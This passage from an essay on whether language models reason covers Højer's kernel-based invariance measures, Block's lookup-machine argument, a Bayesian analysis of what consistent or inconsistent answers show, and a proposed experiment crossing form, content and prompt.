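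A defender of human reasoning could reply that people can reason properly but don't always do so. Studdiford and Lupyan doubt that the errors are just lapses, because people who saw the same questions again tended to repeat their mistakes and even justified them. But they accept that people can step back and recognise the error. If so, the same defence must be available for models. The researchers found that some components of the models they examined responded to the abstract structure of a scenario, while others responded to irrelevant content. Disabling the content-sensitive components reduced the similarity between the models' answers and human ones more than disabling the structure-sensitive components did. A model can therefore represent the structure of a problem and still give an answer that depends on something else.

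### Højer's account of a model as a kernel

Højer grants that models can be approximately consistent but denies that this would be reasoning. Højer treats a language model as a Markov kernel, a function κ that assigns to every context x a probability distribution κ(· | x) over the next token, and defines two properties that such a kernel can have.

The first is transformation invariance. Let T be a set of changes that preserve the logic of a text, such as rewriting a CSV as JSON. The model is approximately invariant if, for every change t in T,

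TV(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

where TV is the total variation distance and ε is a small tolerance. Inferential invariance concerns a rule of inference such as modus ponens, which leads from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". For every set of premises x and conclusion y that the rule connects, the model must satisfy

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

and must continue to do so when x undergoes any of the changes in T. A large ε means that the model reacts to irrelevant changes, and a large δ means that it often fails to draw the conclusion.

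The program that always prints "apples" has an ε of 0, but on a list with 19 pears it gives the right conclusion a probability of 0, so its δ is 1. Together, the two numbers measure both uniformity and the response to content. A model with low values of both would come close to reasoning in the behavioural sense.

The definitions need two changes before they can be applied to chain-of-thought. First, they should use the distributions of final answers. The kernel covers only the next token, and under a line-by-line template that token may well be "Line" for both the CSV and the JSON, so ε would be near zero before the model had copied a single count. Second, they should be limited to questions with exactly one right answer, because a set of premises can have several valid conclusions. "If A then B", "if A then C" and "A" lead to both B and C by modus ponens, but B and C can't both have a probability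 above one half, so δ would be at least 0.5 even for a perfect reasoner.

Højer's main claim is that measuring these quantities "would do no more than illustrate the stability" of the kernel. Training adjusts a model to match the statistics of its data, and nothing in that objective enforces logic, so any logic in the output is a regularity the model has reproduced from the data. Højer adds that models often violate it. Højer proposes replacing the word "reasoning" with "inference", which in statistics means passing from a sample to a generalisation and has no psychological connotations. The paper reports no experiments, but describes a plan to train small transformers on artificial data with a controlled logical structure. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) makes a similar argument. A model given "smoke" often produces "fire" because the words frequently occur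 together, and the result looks like reasoning because people's reasoning shaped the text.

Højer is right that low values of ε and δ don't establish a process, but that doesn't mean the model isn't reasoning. A kernel gives the probability of each output for each input, and almost any system that answers questions has one. A program that answers logic questions by checking every step against the rules of logic has a kernel with an ε and a δ of 0, and it still uses logic when we describe it as a kernel. Because that description omits how the system produces its outputs, it can't show whether the system reasons.

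The argument from training does concern process, but a training objective determines which outputs become more likely, not how the network produces them. A network can predict the last number in a worked sum by associating it with similar sums or by adding, and adding works on more sums. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, often with rewards for correct answers, so matching a body of text isn't their only objective. Højer mentions this stage of training but still describes a model as producing the most likely next token given a corpus. Whether a particular model has learned associations or a procedure is an empirical question, and Højer's planned experiments might help answer it for small models.

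### Block's lookup machine

Block (1981) argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He imagines programmers who list every sensible conversation that two parties could type in an hour. A machine searches the list for conversations that begin with what the user has typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. The machine always responds sensibly, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking.

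A similar machine could store the right answer for every stock list in every form. Its answers would be perfectly consistent and sensitive to content, but it would never compare two counts. So if reasoning is a process, no test of answers alone can prove that it took place.

One objection is that the list of conversations would be impossibly long. Block estimates about 10^1500 of them, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition of intelligence.

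Evidence about a real model only needs to rule out methods that a real model could use. Ten items with counts from 0 to 99 allow 10^20 different lists, far more than any model could have memorised, so memorisation is not a plausible explanation if a model does well on lists drawn at random from these. The model could still be using a simpler shortcut, such as always choosing the item on the first line, which would work if the largest count usually appears there.

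Block also warns against the opposite mistake. If Martians behaved just like people, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent merely because their minds worked differently. Only certain kinds of process, such as looking up stored replies, rule intelligence out. By the same reasoning, a critic of language models has to show that what they do resembles looking up replies in the relevant respect, not just that they work by statistics or unlike a human brain.

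### How far a consistent answer shifts the odds

Behaviour can't prove a process, but it can make one more or less probable. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | reasoner) / P(result | template follower)

A template follower here is a model that takes its answer from the template, not from the stock list. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and ratios further from 1 are stronger evidence. The pass rates in the table below are invented, and the last column assumes that both kinds of model were equally probable at the start.

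| Result | Reasoners | Template followers | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent across forms | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 53% |
| Consistent across forms, with a templated prompt | 99% | 97% | 1.02 | 51% |
| Consistent and content sensitive | 85% | 10% | 8.5 | 89% |
| Inconsistent across forms | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 33% |

Consistency alone raises the probability that a model is a reasoner only from 50% to 53%, because template followers are nearly as consistent as reasoners. Passing a test that also requires content sensitivity raises the probability to 89%, because the added requirement makes the test slightly harder for reasoners but much harder for template followers.

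A templated prompt probably weakens the evidence from consistency. It makes both kinds of model more consistent, but the reasoners had less room to improve, so the ratio tends to move towards 1. If both kinds always passed, passing would not help distinguish them. The ratio could instead increase, for example to 1.22 if the template raised the template followers only from 80% to 81%. But a prompt that dictates the layout and the closing phrase probably helps the template followers more, because their answers depend on the layout.

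The 89% also depends on which alternative is considered. A slot-filling model of the kind *Parrot Mind* describes would copy the 19 pears and answer correctly. If such models passed the joint test 80% of the time, the ratio would be 1.06 and the probability only 52%. Distinguishing them from models that work out the quantities requires a test like the list with "2 dozen" pears.

Repeating the test adds little after the first few passes. The results are not independent, because a model that always answers "apples" passes every time. Ten consistent results would raise the ratio to 1.125^10, or about 3.2, and the probability to 76% only if they were independent. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) makes the related point that asking one model the same question in several contexts can expose the effects of framing, but not errors that come from the model's training data as a whole.

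In *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) give an example of stability without much reasoning. They asked 24 older models 108 yes-or-no questions about geometric figures, in four versions. Some versions added facts or replaced words like "triangle" with invented ones, and one negated the question. Most models did little better than the 51% that always answering no would have scored, and the best, GPT-4, got 72%. Yet with few exceptions, each model's results did not differ significantly between versions.

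Part of that stability may come from the statistical test. McNemar's test compares how many outcomes changed in each direction, so, like a comparison of accuracies, it can miss changes that cancel out. But canceling changes don't easily explain why the small model gemma-1.1-2b scored exactly 49.07% on all four versions when the prompt included solved examples. A program that always answers "yes" would get the same score, so the model, like the "apples" program, was probably giving the same answer to every question.

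*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) calls invariance a fundamental requirement for trustworthy reasoning agents and recommends testing it by comparing a model's answers with each other. This requires no answer key, but a model that always answers "yes" would pass. *FormInv* (2026) tests models on restated mathematical theorems. Most of these theorems are true, so a model biased towards "true" could look invariant. To address this, *FormInv* adds controls that balance true and false statements.

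### What inconsistent answers show

With the invented rates above, an inconsistent result lowers the probability that a model is a reasoner from 50% to 33%. This is stronger evidence than a consistent result provides, but it assumes that reasoners are rarely inconsistent. They may be inconsistent quite often if one of the forms is hard to read, because a model can misread a count and still reason correctly from the wrong number. Suppose one form is a blurred photograph, and reasoners now give inconsistent answers 40% of the time and template followers 45%. The ratio of these rates is 0.89, so an inconsistent result lowers the probability only to 47%.

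Ordinary mistakes can also look like inconsistency when each problem is restated in many forms. In *FormInv*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 86% accurate but answered half of the theorems inconsistently across restatements. The second figure may add little to the first, because a model that is right 86% of the time and makes independent mistakes would get five restatements of a theorem all right only 47% of the time. Accuracy and invariance had an almost perfect positive correlation across the nine models in *FormInv*.

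Researchers should be equally careful when interpreting a drop in variety. If a line-by-line template reduces the range of answers, it may have replaced the model's reasoning with a stock response, or it may have helped the model reason to the only right answer. Even when asked which fruit to put in the window, a model with a good reason to prefer plums should recommend them every time. The drop is evidence against reasoning only if the model still recommends plums when that reason no longer holds, for instance when the plums are rotten.

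A coherent trace from a model isn't much evidence of correct reasoning either. Li and colleagues compared 192,000 traces from 18 models with 1,346 records of people thinking aloud. People's reasoning became incoherent when they went wrong, but the models' incorrect traces were still highly coherent, so coherence is weaker evidence of correctness in a model's trace than in a person's.

### An experiment that crosses form, content and prompt

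To separate these explanations, an experimenter can vary the form, the content and the prompt independently and test every combination. For the stock list, the conditions could be:

| Factor | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Form | Sentence; CSV; JSON |
| Content | Original list; 19 pears; 12 plums, which should make no difference; "2 dozen" pears |
| Prompt | Forced direct answer; open request for steps; line-by-line template; control template |

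This gives 48 combinations. Each needs many lists with different items and counts, so that no item or position is right more often than the others. The lists should also be longer than three items, because if models already answer correctly in every form without steps, adding steps can't improve their answers.

The control template has the same layout as the line-by-line template but leaves out the counts and comparisons needed to reach the answer. It could tell the model to write each line number and item name without the count, then the usual closing phrase and the answer. If the answers are just as uniform with this template, the written counts and comparisons weren't necessary for the uniformity. The model can still compare the counts internally, so this control removes only the written work.

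The experimenter would then measure the distance between forms for each list, record whether the answer changed exactly when it should, and check every transcription against the list. The table shows how to interpret the main outcomes.

| Line-by-line template | Control template | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform answers that follow the content | Answers less uniform or less sensitive to content | The written work makes the answers alike |
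| Uniform answers that follow the content | Same result | The model does the work without writing it down |
| Uniform answers that ignore the content | Same result | The shared layout fixes the answer |
| Uniform answers that follow plain counts but fail on "2 dozen" | Either result | The model copies numbers without working out the quantities |
| Different answers, with faulty copies in some forms | Either result | The model misreads those forms, and its reasoning remains untested |
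| Different answers despite correct copies | Either result | The original form still influences the answer |

A model that changes its answer after any edit could pass the test with 19 pears by luck, but it would fail on the list with 12 plums.

The first outcome is the best evidence that the model reasons in writing. The second is also compatible with reasoning, but a researcher who looked only at the trace would miss any reasoning that occurred. Either outcome would meet the behavioural definition for this kind of problem. How strongly either supports a claim about process depends on how often a model without that process would produce the same pattern.

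An experimenter could test the process more directly by editing a count in the model's transcription, much as Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into traces. If the answer follows the edited count, the model is using the transcription. If it follows the original list, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have corrected the mistake or may never have used the transcription.
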